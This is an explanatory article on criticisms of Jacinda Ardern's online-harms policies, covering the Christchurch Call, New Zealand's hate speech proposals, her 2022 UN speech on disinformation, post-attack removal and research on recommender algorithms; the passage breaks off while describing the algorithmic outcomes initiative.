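# Criticisms of Jacinda Ardern's approach to online harms, and her replies

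## 2019: The Christchurch Call and the first objections

The Christchurch Call is a voluntary pledge by governments and online companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months to the day after the attack that prompted it.

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist shot and killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and wounded another 40. He wore a body camera and broadcast the first 17 minutes on Facebook Live. The live video drew about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, according to the Victoria University of Wellington working paper *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021). Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them as they were uploaded.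 More than a month later people were still finding re-edited versions on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon, backed the Christchurch Call at its launch. Its three-page text contains "collective, voluntary commitments". Governments promise to counter the causes of extremism through education and fighting inequality, enforce existing laws against extremist content, and "consider" further action, including regulation. Companies promise to try to prevent uploads of this content, immediately and permanently remove what gets through, hear appeals, reduce the risk from livestreaming and publish figures on what they take down. Together, governments and companies promise research, work with civil society and a process for responding quickly after an attack.

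In a commitment that matters a good deal for later arguments, the companies undertake to examine whether their algorithms and other systems lead people to terrorist and violent extremist content or spread it more widely, and "to implement changes where this occurs". Any reporting on this is not to reveal trade secrets. The preamble requires that all action proceed "without compromising human rights and fundamental freedoms, including freedom of expression". The pledge carries no penalties. Two days after the launch, Global Partners Digital's *The Christchurch Call* (2019) pointed out that the pledge also had no means of follow-up or monitoring.

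### Objections to the text

Digital rights groups welcomed parts of the Call but objected to a handful of clauses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group, called the first government commitment, on education and inequality, a refreshing departure from the usual, and it liked the promises of published rules and an appeals process. Access Now (2019), an international digital rights organisation, thought the Call was more measured than the European Union's proposed regulation on terrorist content or Australia's new law threatening social media executives with criminal penalties.

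The most widely shared complaint was about the Call's failure to define "terrorist" and "violent extremist", which leaves each government and company to decide what the terms mean. EFF named Jordan and Spain as supporters that had used anti-terror measures to silence speech, and Access Now added that Jordan had prosecuted journalists under its terror laws for reporting critical of the government. Jordan was a significant supporter, whose king hosted a round table with the technology companies alongside Ardern on the morning of the summit. The joint paper *Civil Society Positions on Christchurch Call Pledge* (Badii, Decker, Esterhuysen and colleagues, 2019) warned that without oversight governments could use the Call as "proxy legislation" against critics, journalists and minorities.

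Global Partners Digital made the more modest version of this point, which is the hardest to answer. No agreed definition of terrorism exists, and a summit organised in weeks was not the place to write one. But the drafters could have added a warning against using the terms to restrict legitimate speech. The Call's human rights clauses, which Jordan also signed, provide part of that protection by tying enforcement to international human rights law.

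EFF most sharply criticised the promise to prevent uploads. In practice this means upload filters, software that checks a file before anyone else can see it and blocks it if it matches known material or if a classifier judges it extremist. Access Now argued that such judgements usually need a person who can weigh the context. The same footage may be propaganda in one post and journalism in another. Badii and colleagues worried that instant deletion destroys the kind of evidence of atrocities that prosecutors, including those at the International Criminal Court, have relied on. They also expected filters to spread to other kinds of speech.

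The Christchurch video is awkward for both sides. Of the copies that Facebook removed on the first day, software blocked four in five at upload, and it is difficult to see how human moderators alone could have kept up. That is good evidence for filters that match copies of a known video, but much weaker evidence for filters that have to recognise new material, since Facebook's systems failed to recognise the original livestream. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, came close to drawing this distinction in *Our Statement on the Christchurch Process* (2019). It conceded that removing explicit attack videos might make sense, but argued that companies can identify them with certainty only after the attack. The Call does not make this distinction, and its one concession is a right to appeal against "a decision to decline the upload".

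The critics also wanted the Call confined to social media. Its commitments apply to "online service providers", a term that could include companies that connect homes to the internet, register domain names or deliver other firms' web pages. Blocking at that level can cut off a whole site instead of a single post. EFF had a recent example from New Zealand, where internet providers had blocked sites such as the message board 8chan after the attack without a court order. New Zealand officials told civil society groups that they were aiming at social media platforms, and the Internet Governance Project recorded an assurance that neither infrastructure nor encryption was in scope. The upload commitment refers to "social media and similar content-sharing services", but the rest of the text has no such limit, and New Zealand's oral assurance does not bind other governments.

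In the Call, governments promise to encourage ethical standards in the reporting of terrorist events. Courtney Radsch of the Committee to Protect Journalists objected in RNZ's *Christchurch Call and response* (2019) that oppressive governments use the same kind of language to justify crackdowns on political reporting. She asked how a government "encourages" an editor, and whether veiled punishments would count. The clause protects "responsible coverage" but does not specify who decides what is responsible.

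European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, thought the emphasis on removing content was misplaced. EDRi's *Christchurch call* (2019) argued that platforms earn their money from behavioural advertising, that polarising and violent posts hold attention, and that those who drafted the Call had avoided this subject to get the companies to sign. That goes a little far, since the Call included a commitment to review algorithms, which Global Partners Digital welcomed. But a company could meet that commitment without disclosing what its review found.

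### A closed drafting process and Ardern's answer to it

Nobody seriously disputes the complaint about process. New Zealand and France negotiated the text with other governments and the companies. Access Now reported that civil society groups received it two working days before their only meeting, which was held to discuss how to carry out the Call, not what it should contain. Farzaneh Badiei, who had worked on the joint civil society paper (where her name appears as Badii), was blunter in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (2024). She recalled that the governments consulted civil society after finalising the text and permitted no changes.

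InternetNZ, a New Zealand internet organisation, was the one partial exception. It joined an informal advisory group in early April at the invitation of Ardern's team. Its chief executive, Carter, wrote in *Reporting back* that he had commented on drafts and passed on the essence of other groups' concerns. So the drafters heard some of the objections in time to act on them, but second-hand, through an organisation the government had picked, while most of the people objecting had no text to read.

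Ardern responded by attending Voices for Action, a meeting her government held in Paris on 14 May, the day before the summit, reportedly over French objections. About forty people came from research, civil liberties and counter-extremism groups. According to Carter, she rearranged her schedule to arrive early and stayed longer than planned. EFF described several hours of direct engagement and called it "rather unprecedented". Ardern acknowledged at the meeting that in a crisis governments want to act immediately and look to existing levers. EFF itself described those levers as often meaning censorship and surveillance, and complained that the text released the next day endorsed them anyway.

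She also conceded the point about process. EDRi quoted her as saying that consultation had been "sacrificed" for speed, and the Internet Governance Project credited her with asking how to lead the work better in future. Carter, who observed both of the next day's meetings, wrote that she repeated some of the groups' concerns to the companies and then to the heads of government. He disclosed that the New Zealand government had paid half his travel costs. He and a French colleague were allowed to observe the summit but not to speak. Newshub's *Jacinda Ardern defends United States no-show at Christchurch Call* (2019) reported that journalists had to leave after the opening statements, against New Zealand's wishes.

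The lasting result was the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, which New Zealand and France set up to make up for the lack of consultation. Leaders announced it at a meeting at the United Nations on 23 September 2019. Its members come from affected communities, human rights and digital rights organisations, violence prevention groups and advocates of an open internet. Their job is to advise governments and companies on carrying out the commitments while respecting human rights. By May 2020 the network had 44 members.

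The network gave civil society an ongoing role in the work, which it had lacked in May. It also partly answered the complaint that the drafters had left out Muslims, since Anjum Rahman of the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand was one of three members who addressed the leaders in New York. Another, Dia Kayyali of the human rights group WITNESS (2019), thanked New Zealand for bringing civil society in, but told the leaders that the pace of the work favoured professional organisations from English-speaking countries and Europe over the communities most affected by extremist content and its removal.

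None of this changed the text of the pledge, which kept its undefined terms, the commitment to prevent uploads and the broad phrase "online service providers". By May 2020 the number of participating countries had grown to 48. Advisers can persuade a company to read "violent extremist" narrowly, but they have no comparable influence over a prosecutor in Amman. EFF, by then a member of the network, was troubled in September that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was among the speakers, and blamed his rhetoric in large part for a rise in attacks on Muslims in India.

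### The shared database

That September, EFF also criticized the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. The companies that signed the Call promised to invest in it. GIFCT's main tool is a shared database of hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a string of numbers that software computes from an image or video. When one member company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash to the database, and the others can check their own users' uploads against it without exchanging the video. This is quick and fairly private, but one company's mistake can spread to the rest.

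EFF complained that nobody outside the companies knew what they were putting into the database, how many false positives it produced or how many users appealed. GIFCT announced at the same United Nations meeting that it would become an independent organisation. EFF doubted that it would be independent, because an industry board would still govern it and social media companies would still provide most of its money.

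The first of EFF's questions got a partial answer within a year. GIFCT's transparency report for 2020, which Bromell summarises, put the database at more than 300,000 hashes and limited it to organisations on a United Nations sanctions list and to declared incidents such as the Christchurch attack. That narrows the definition problem considerably, at least for this one tool. It also gave a breakdown by type:

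| Content in the database, July 2020 | Share |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 72% |
| Graphic violence against defenceless people | 16.9% |
| Footage and other material from the Christchurch, Halle and Glendale attackers | 8.9% |
| Radicalisation, recruitment, instruction | 2.1% |
| Imminent credible threat | 0.1% |

Attackers' own material, the kind that prompted the Call and the easiest to justify removing, made up less than a tenth of the total. Nearly three quarters was "glorification", where a moderator has to judge what a post means. An error rate would be most informative for this category, but the breakdown does not include one.

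### The American refusal

The United States did not attend the Paris meeting or sign the Call. The White House said it supported the Call's goals but was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement", and its officials raised free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House will not sign on to Christchurch agreement* (2019) also reported the administration's alternative view that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech". Ardern played down the absence, telling Newshub that the Americans had issued a statement giving "broad support for the principles of what we were trying to achieve".

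American commentators were blunter. In *To Fight 'Extremism,' Journalists Are Praising Online Censorship*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Gillespie (2019) called it "absolutely terrifying" that governments and technology giants would sign even a non-binding agreement to stop uploads. His deeper objection was that the two were "openly working together to decide what is and is not acceptable speech". But much of his evidence did not concern the Call. He cited the New Zealand chief censor's ban on the video and the gunman's manifesto, which carried up to 10 years in prison for possession. The censor had imposed that ban in March under domestic law, before the Call existed.

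Tom Rogan wrote in the Washington Examiner on the day of the summit that the administration "had to reject" the Call. He had explained his underlying worry in March, in the same publication's *Christchurch massacre reminds us to treasure the First Amendment*. Most people would agree that the livestream was harmful, he argued, but the Chinese government also counts criticism of Xi Jinping as "harmful information". This is the definition problem again, but the example fits the Call less well because China did not support it. Jordan did, and would have been a better example.

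Ardern had defended her approach before the summit in a *New York Times* article, *How To Stop The Next Christchurch Massacre*. She called freedom of expression an integral pillar of society and wrote that it "does not include the freedom to broadcast mass murder". Few of her critics disputed this. They objected to the pledge because it covers a much larger and vaguer range of material than footage of murders, and her statement does not address that objection. Much the same dispute arose again after her 2022 speech on disinformation at the United Nations.

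Others disputed the constitutional argument. Just Security's *Christchurch Calls and Washington Isn't Answering* described the refusal as baffling, because the text was non-binding and only asked governments to "consider" action. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) concluded that a close reading did not support the White House's position, and a commentary from Stanford Law School noted that the United States had endorsed similar language through the G7 a year earlier. These points are persuasive against the claim that signing would have forced the U.S. government to censor anyone.

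The fact that the Call is voluntary does not answer a narrower objection from James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell Tech who was also critical of the administration's record on extremism. First Amendment Watch quotes him as saying that government should not be "encouraging" platforms to do more than the law requires, or could require under the First Amendment. He was objecting to government pressure even when platforms are free to refuse. The Internet Governance Project had made the same case in Paris without relying on American law. It argued that courts check a state that censors directly, and users and the market check a platform that moderates on its own account, but neither check works properly when governments press platforms to remove speech.

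The United States joined the Call on 7 May 2021, under President Biden. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (Psaki, 2021) praised the Call's language on human rights but said the United States would take no steps that violated the First Amendment or reasonable expectations of privacy. This one-sentence reservation was enough to overcome the obstacle that had kept the country out in 2019, which suggests that the obstacle was at least as much political as legal. The reservation covers only the American government's own actions, so it does not limit what companies remove at other governments' urging, including posts by Americans.

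## 2021 to 2026: Free speech, hate speech and disinformation

In June 2021 Ardern's government proposed a new hate speech offence carrying up to three years in prison. It would have had legal force, unlike the Christchurch Call, the pledge critics had objected to in 2019. The proposal had no formal connection with the Call, but both were responses to the mosque attacks, and critics have since used one as evidence about the other.

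### The hate speech proposals

New Zealand's existing hate speech law, in the Human Rights Act 1993, prohibits publishing threatening, abusive or insulting words that are likely to excite hostility against a group, or bring it into contempt, because of colour, race, or ethnic or national origins, but not because of religion. Soon after the attack Ardern called this a gap. The New Zealand Law Society's *Robust public discussion on "hate speech" needed, says Justice Minister* quotes her as saying the government had to be "really cautious" about free speech in closing it.

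She was less cautious in another interview on the AM Show, a breakfast television programme, where she said the government would target "examples where when you see it, you know it". The remark predates the 2021 proposals. David Seymour, leader of the libertarian ACT party, quoted it against her in a 2020 election campaign statement, Scoop's *Hate Speech Laws Divisive And Dangerous*.

Seymour first replied, in a statement published by ACT New Zealand, that inciting a person to commit violence was already an offence under the Crimes Act 1961, so Ardern did not need a new law if that was all she wanted to stop. He added that her test was "deeply subjective", as were legal tests that depend on whether words are insulting or offensive. He was right that a criminal court needs a better standard than recognising something on sight. But "insulting" was already in the Human Rights Act, so his complaint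 applied as much to the old law as to any new one. Seymour accepted this, and in ACT New Zealand's *PM's confusion over hate speech law deeply worrying* he called for the hate speech laws to be repealed altogether, noting that nobody had been prosecuted under the "racial disharmony" provisions since 1979.

A Royal Commission into the attack reported in November 2020 and recommended extending hate speech law to cover religion. On 25 June 2021 the government published six proposals for consultation. The most contentious would have protected more groups, created a new offence in the Crimes Act, and raised the maximum penalty to three years in prison or a $50,000 fine. The offence would have been to intentionally incite, stir up, maintain or normalise hatred against a protected group by being threatening, abusive or insulting. In RNZ's *Hate speech laws translated from legalese*, a Ministry of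 Justice official explained that hatred implied extreme dislike or disgust, and that "maintain or normalise" covered speech that reinforces hatred people already feel. The offence would therefore have been broad enough to cover speech that changed no one's mind.

The government defended its hate speech proposal badly. A television interviewer asked the justice minister, Kris Faafoi, whether millennials could be prosecuted for expressing hatred of baby boomers over house prices, and he answered "potentially", depending on what they said and intended. On 28 June Ardern told the AM Show that the proposal was about inciting violence and abuse against a whole group. Newshub's *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern under attack for defence of hate speech proposals* (2021) quoted her as saying that some of the interviewer's examples "feel like a trivialisation" of the attack. She also said the proposal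 did not include political opinion.

Tova O'Brien (2021), in *Jacinda Ardern has misled the public and shut down debate*, checked these statements against the government's discussion document. Under the document's wording, inciting violence was only one way of committing the offence, and the protected characteristics could include "some or all" of the other grounds in the Human Rights Act, one of which is political opinion. By the evening news Ardern had partly conceded. BSA's *Hogan and Discovery Ltd* (2021), a broadcasting regulator's decision on a complaint about that bulletin, has the transcript. "There's a range of factors, incitement of violence is one of them," she said. She added that Cabinet had removed political opinion, but people could recommend putting it back. The regulator dismissed the complaint because the item was political analysis, so it did not rule on whose reading of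 the document was correct.

O'Brien overstated her case too. She said the threshold was as low as insulting someone, but the offence would also have required an intention to stir up, maintain or normalise hatred. Still, Ardern had described the offence more narrowly than her own government's document did, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about how later governments would use it.

Ardern also assured RNZ (*Hate speech law proposals*, 2021) that law enforcement, not the government, would determine whether someone's speech crossed the threshold. But prosecutions needed the approval of the Attorney-General, who is a government minister, and the proposals kept that requirement. It guards against frivolous cases, but it also gives a politician a say in who is prosecuted.

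Ardern's best argument was that religious groups lacked protection. The alternative to changing the law, she said on the AM Show, was to tell them "sorry, no, these laws won't apply for you". Seymour answered in ACT New Zealand's *PM on Hate Speech* that the government had decided to change the law well before the Royal Commission reported. The timing supports him, since a review was under way in 2019 and Ardern campaigned on tougher laws in 2020. He also predicted, wrongly, that the government would change the law "no matter what New Zealanders say".

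The consultation drew 19,228 submissions, about 15,000 of them on a form pre-filled by the Free Speech Union, a New Zealand campaign group. More people opposed the proposals than supported them. The Ministry of Justice said in its summary, *Proposals against incitement of hatred and discrimination*, that misunderstanding was widespread and that some submitters did not realise the country already had incitement laws. The Human Rights Commission, the Law Society and Amnesty International supported the intention behind some or all of the proposals, with caveats. But the commission, like Ardern's critics, opposed protecting political opinion, and it cited political opinion's direct connection to freedom of expression (Scoop, *Political Opinion Should Be Excluded From Hate Speech Protections*).

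In November 2022 a new justice minister, Kiri Allan, cut the proposed changes to one, adding religious belief. She asked the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews legislation, to study the rest, according to 1News' *Govt waters down hate speech reforms, National unconvinced* (2022). Chris Hipkins, who succeeded Ardern as prime minister, dropped the religion bill in February 2023 and referred the issue to the Law Commission too. The Free Speech Union had likened the bill to a blasphemy law. In Scoop's *Scrapped hate speech laws a failure to listen to the Royal Commission*, the Human Rights Commission said that withdrawing it left religious communities vulnerable. In RNZ's *Hate speech law 'too important to rush through'* (2023), Abdur Razzaq of the Federation of Islamic Associations welcomed the referral, though he thought people had hijacked the debate for political reasons.

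The referral ended in March 2024, when the next government's justice minister told the Law Commission to stop its work on hate speech. In July 2026 the commission published a review of hate crime, which covered existing offences, such as assault or vandalism, when motivated by hostility towards a group. It recommended reforming the existing law without creating new offences. Hate speech was outside the review's formal scope, and Gay Express' *NZ Law Commission Urges Stronger Hate Crime Protections* reported that the commission made no recommendations on it. The critics won this dispute, and the gap Ardern identified in 2019 remains.

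### The United Nations speech

On 23 September 2022 Ardern addressed the United Nations General Assembly. Much of the official text, in Scoop's *PM Speech* (2022), is about the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council veto and nuclear disarmament. She turned to online speech after calling on states to join the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. She said that war had changed, and that traditional combat now came with "cyber-attacks, prolific disinformation, and manipulation of whole communities and societies".

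Ardern granted that a lie, unlike a bullet, does not take a life, but she argued that a lie told repeatedly across many platforms might lead people to take up arms or become complicit in atrocities. She said these new weapons therefore required "the same level of action and activity" as the old ones. Countries had responded to the old weapons with "international rules, norms and expectations" and had never seen these as a threat to individual liberties, and she said "the same must apply now."

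Ardern then qualified her remarks, saying that New Zealand values the right to protest and that upholding such values today means "protecting a free, secure and open internet". She said this did not rule out "transparency, expectations or even rules", if leaders first worked out correctly what they wanted to stop. "Surely we can start with violent extremism and terrorist content online," she said. She described the Call's work, including a project announced that week to help researchers study how automated systems curate what people see online.

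She said this research would also help in understanding "mis and disinformation". Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is intended to deceive. She accepted that leaders were right to worry that even the lightest measures "could be misinterpreted as being hostile to the values of free speech". She said "I cannot tell you today what the answer is to this challenge", but was certain that leaders could not ignore it. She asked how anyone could end a war that people believed to be legal and noble, or "tackle climate change if people do not believe it exists", and how governments could uphold the rights of people subjected to "hateful and dangerous rhetoric and ideology". She proposed diplomacy, dialogue and cooperation on "solutions that do not undermine human rights, but enhance them", and asked more countries to consider joining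 the Call.

### The case against the speech

J.D. Tuccille made the fullest American case against her in Reason's *New Zealand P.M. Jacinda Ardern Peddles Government Censorship to an International Audience*. He argued that she had treated promotion of terrorism, undefined extremism, disinformation and ideas that the powerful find threatening as one category of dangerous speech. EFF had complained in 2019 about undefined terms in the Christchurch Call, and Tuccille thought her speech made that problem much bigger. Any rules would also need someone to decide what was true, and he expected government officials to do it.

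He then looked at which governments these would be. Britain, a supporter of the Call, was debating an Online Safety Bill that EFF said would let officials silence users directly. The European Union had adopted a Digital Services Act that one human rights group warned would push companies to delete legal posts. Authoritarian states had copied Germany's law on social media. In the United States, another supporter, officials had pressured platforms to suppress views that the First Amendment protects from government action.

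Tuccille was arguing about who would apply international rules on speech if they ever came about, and the record of the likely candidates is fair evidence for that. None of these examples came from the Call, though, and Germany passed its law two years before the Call existed. He treated Ardern's words less fairly. He joined her line on the right to protest directly to the one about rules, leaving out the sentence between them on a free and open internet. He also wrote that she "demands" international rules comparable to those for weapons. She drew that comparison, but she proposed no such rules for disinformation and had said she did not have the answer.

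New Zealand's Free Speech Union offered a more temperate criticism. In *Governments are often wrong and there is ample evidence*, Ani O'Brien (2022), a member of the union's council, wrote that Ardern was "not an evil genius" and probably had no wish to be a dictator. She objected that governments are often wrong and pass their powers on to their successors. She cited the Dawn Raids, a policy under both main parties for which Ardern had apologised to Pacific communities. She did not trust Ardern or the opposition leader, Christopher Luxon, to decide what counted as misinformation.

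This is a good argument against giving any government that job. It does not depend on Ardern's motives, and it is supported by what happened in June 2021, when she and her justice minister publicly disagreed about what their proposal would prohibit. But it goes too far as a description of the speech. O'Brien wrote that Ardern was calling for government to expand its powers over thought and speech, and the text contains no such call.

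Nick Hanne, in *Full of Sound and Fury*, a later article for the union, argued that the American constitution defeats the whole project. The largest platforms have their headquarters in the United States, where courts will uphold an American's right to post what the First Amendment permits. Once such content is up, he wrote, no foreign prime minister can get it taken down. That is a serious obstacle for a foreign government trying to force worldwide removal, but a much smaller one for the Call. The First Amendment restrains the American government and leaves private companies free to set their own rules, so Facebook could remove the Christchurch video without a court's permission.

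Hanne made a stronger argument when he asked for a consistent standard. The footage of George Floyd's murder stayed online, and many people thought it necessary for public education, so he asked why the Australian authorities wanted to remove footage of a non-fatal attack on a Sydney bishop. He agreed that the mosque footage was unacceptable, but wanted the people calling for removal to explain how to decide which footage should be removed and which should stay, and Ardern's speech gave no guidance on that.

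### "A weapon of war"

The best-known summary of the speech is that Ardern called free speech a weapon of war. Grabien's *Flashback* headline on a clip of the speech puts "a Weapon of War" in quotation marks. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, wrote that she had declared free speech "a virtual weapon of war".

The weapons Ardern named were cyber-attacks, disinformation and manipulation, not free speech. She used the words "free speech" once, to describe values that "we value so highly". Turley also claimed that she wanted to address disbelief about climate change by silencing people with opposing views, which she did not propose. He had a better point when he argued that her praise of free speech settles little, because a leader can profess loyalty to the principle while calling for exceptions so broad that little of it remains. He found that combination chilling.

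In September 2023, Turley presented the speech as her "latest attack", delivered on a return to the United Nations, but his description matches her address of a year earlier. Durban Local reported in September 2023 that a year-old video of that address was gaining traction on social media. Ardern was also speaking on the sidelines of the 2023 General Assembly, which may explain the mix-up. Other critics got the date right. For example, NewsBusters' *ABC Fawns Over Former New Zealand Prime Minister's Censorship Plans* (2023) complained that she had moved quickly from terrorism to "disagreeing with the left on climate change".

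That complaint deserves more attention than the slogan, because her wording does extend the case beyond terrorism. "Start with" implies a next step, which she soon named. Much of what she said about disinformation concerned war between states, and her question about a war that people think noble clearly referred to Russia. Her climate question, however, was about people who do not believe in climate change, as they are entitled not to in a democracy, and it involved no hostile power. Misinformation also includes much lawful opinion, since the people who spread it are sincere. She compared all of this to weapons, in a speech that also argued for abolishing one class of weapon entirely.

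She asked only for research, dialogue, and more signatures on a pledge about terrorist and violent extremist content. She did not ask anyone to remove false statements or punish people for making them, so the claim that she called for censoring climate sceptics is wrong. It is still reasonable to worry about where her argument leads, because anyone who accepts that disinformation requires as much action as weapons do has accepted a case for measures much stronger than research. Her own condition, that leaders first correctly identify what they want to prevent, would limit this danger considerably, but she did not meet it for disinformation.

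### Ardern's replies

When interviewers have asked Ardern what she wants from the platforms, she has usually talked about transparency. In 2022 she took questions about the Call at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, and Lucire published some of her answers. She said people cannot necessarily determine what they see online, because systems curate it for them in real time. In her view, "greater transparency around content creation and algorithmic outcomes" was needed whether the concern was disinformation, suicidal ideation or violent extremism.

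Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter that October tested this position, since he had promised to loosen the platform's approach to banning users and had just posted, then deleted, a conspiracy theory. In The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* (2022), published on 1 November, Ardern said that platforms like Twitter had "a huge responsibility" and could do great harm if misused. She said she hoped Musk would "stick strongly to the principle of transparency", which he had said was his aim. She did not ask him to keep any ban or take down any post.

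This partly answers Tuccille, because publishing research on a recommender system does not require an official to decide what is true. But in a speech the same day, Ardern said the purpose of such research was to "build effective interventions to protect and empower people with choices", and she did not specify the interventions. Her phrase could cover a setting that lets users turn off recommendations, which would trouble few of her critics, or a rule that makes platforms demote whatever a ministry considers misinformation, which would confirm their fears.

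By September 2023 she had left office and was the Call's special envoy. On ABC's *Good Morning America* on 20 September, she said the aim was to "rid the online environment of violent extremism and terrorism" and described artificial intelligence as the next challenge in that field. She did not mention disinformation. NewsBusters objected that the host, Robin Roberts, never asked what would protect ordinary political speech, which is a fair criticism of the interview.

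Ardern came closer to addressing the subject at the General Assembly that month. GZERO Media's *Fighting online hate* quotes her contrasting the view that people should be able to publish "just about anything" with the situation in countries where they can publish nothing. She suggested that governments start from shared values, including human rights and an open internet, instead of national positions. The Call's text had included those values since 2019, but this had not settled how supporters such as Jordan would use their own definitions.

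In January 2026 Ardern took the side of a speaker whom others wanted to exclude. She was among the first to pull out of Adelaide Writers' Week after its organisers dropped Randa Abdel-Fattah, a Sydney writer and critic of Israel who had made inflammatory social media posts. A hostile columnist in The Spectator Australia's *Kiwi life* (2026) found this "very odd", which it is if one believes that Ardern regards free speech as a weapon. Choosing a festival's guests is very different from making criminal law, but her withdrawal fits poorly with Turley's picture of her as leader of a movement against free speech.

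On 1 November 2026, Ardern spoke at "The Art of Disagreement", an event at the Sydney Opera House. According to EconoTimes' *Ardern Urges Financial Security for Public Trust, The Guardian Reports*, she described the Christchurch attack as a turning point in her understanding of how people could use online platforms to incite violence. But she traced political frustration largely to the insecurity that came with globalisation, and urged leaders to "rebuild trust by building financial security". She also criticised politicians for worsening polarisation and asked them to avoid binary thinking and the language of violence. Her advice in Sydney was mostly about how politicians should govern and speak, whereas in 2022 she had asked how governments could act if people believed false things.

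## 2021 to 2026: Faster removal and the missing evidence on algorithms

In April 2021 Ardern said it was unrealistic to expect the internet to be free of all content that worried her. "I don't think we've set ourselves necessarily that unrealistic goal," she said in RNZ's *Ridding internet of all concerning content would be 'unrealistic goal'* (2021). "What we've wanted all along is really practical outcomes."

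The pledge did set that goal. Its full title is the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online. Ardern's replacement goal, "meaningful progress" in reducing the content and reacting quickly to attacks, is more sensible but has no numerical target. There is reasonable evidence that companies now take down an attacker's broadcast faster than they did in 2019. Research under the Call has not established whether their recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, now promote extremist content less often.

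### Removal after an attack

After the Christchurch mosque attacks, the Call's supporters agreed on a crisis response protocol under which governments and companies alert one another and remove footage when an attack has an online element. In 2021, Ardern described it as almost a 24/7 international emergency response system. She said the world had not seen "that kind of rapid proliferation" since the mosque attacks, but that her government would have liked better communication between platforms in a recent incident.

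The first test came in October 2019, when a gunman who had tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, broadcast his attack on Twitch, Amazon's streaming service. Twitch said that about five people watched live and about 2,200 more saw the recording in the half hour before the company removed it. The Christchurch video had drawn about 4,000 views by the same point, and 1.5 million copies followed. Paul Ash, Ardern's special representative on the Call, credited the new crisis measures with slowing the spread of the Halle material. The measures may have helped, but the Halle stream also started with a much smaller audience than the Christchurch one.

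In May 2022 a white supremacist who cited the Christchurch gunman as an inspiration killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. Twitch said it removed the video within minutes, according to RNZ's *Slaves to the algorithm?* (2022). InternetNZ's Andrew Cushen said this showed "how far we've come". But clips kept circulating, and people used anonymous accounts to send the footage to survivors of the Christchurch attack. The Washington Post reported that only 22 people watched the stream live, but one copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views.

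The time taken to stop the original broadcast has fallen, but it is a poor guide to how many people eventually see the footage. Ardern's statement about proliferation was fair when she made it, but the Buffalo attack weakened it a year later. Jordan Carter, then stepping down as InternetNZ's chief executive, was more careful. He told RNZ that the Call "hasn't eliminated it, but it's made it less visible" on the main platforms, and that copies still reach "tiny, obscure forums" that nobody will ever fully control.

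The protocol also works better for a single attack with one video than for a long conflict that keeps producing new footage. In November 2023 the Call's leaders conceded that a "massive amount" of terrorist content had spread since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, according to a paper obtained by Axios (*New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, 2023).

Platforms seemed to do worse at everyday moderation than at crisis response. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the platforms' reporting tools to flag 530 anti-Muslim posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube. The companies failed to act on 89% of them. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the ignored posts included "glorification of the killer in Christchurch" and that the companies had broken a solemn vow to the victims' families.

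The Center chose the posts itself, so its figure shows how companies respond to complaints about content that a campaign group considers hateful, not how much of that content exists or how many people see it. Much anti-Muslim abuse also falls outside the Call. But almost any definition of violent extremist content would include praise for the Christchurch killer, and companies that had promised to remove such material immediately should have done so without being asked again.

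### From removal to algorithms

Companies had also promised in the 2019 pledge to review algorithms that might drive users towards extremist content. Ardern said in April 2021 that only about 10 percent of the Call's members considered a better understanding of algorithms an important first step, and that she would probably give it higher priority. She was thinking particularly of YouTube, where she said the Christchurch gunman had found much of his material. She said she had telephoned its chief executive as soon as she read this in the Royal Commission's report.

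By May 2022 Ardern was calling "algorithm transparency" the next step and asking how to deter people from "going down those rabbit holes". That month Carter judged that transparency, on the agenda in Paris in 2019, was the area that had "made the least progress". He had been close to the Call from the start and was otherwise fairly generous about it, so his criticism carries some weight.

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a recommender system gives to content, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose extremist posts would make up 2 of every 10,000 posts that users see in a chronological feed, but make up 3 of every 10,000 in the ranked feed. The system amplifies those posts by 50%. To calculate this, a researcher needs a way to identify the posts, a record of what users saw, and a record of what the chronological feed would have shown them. Without the baseline, the researcher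 can tell how common the posts are, but not whether the ranking software is responsible.

There are good theoretical reasons to study whether recommender algorithms contribute to extremism. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022), an expert report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, describes a feedback loop. A recommender system learns from what users click, but they can only click on what it has already shown them. Over time this may narrow what they see. People also have a small bias towards sharing posts that are angry, false or hostile to a rival political group, and the loop could magnify this bias until some users reach violent extremism.

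That argument is about what could happen, and Knott and colleagues said the public had very little data on what actually happens. They concluded that the best methods for finding out were those companies already used internally to study their users. They proposed that companies use these methods to test whether recommender systems affect users' attitudes towards terrorist and violent extremist content. Their talks with Twitter and with the Call's working group on algorithms contributed to the project that Ardern announced in September 2022.

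### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

New Zealand and Microsoft paid for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with the United States and Twitter as the other partners. RNZ's *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022) put the cost at about US$1.5 million over nine months. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, was to build tools that let outside researchers study a platform's data without seeing it.

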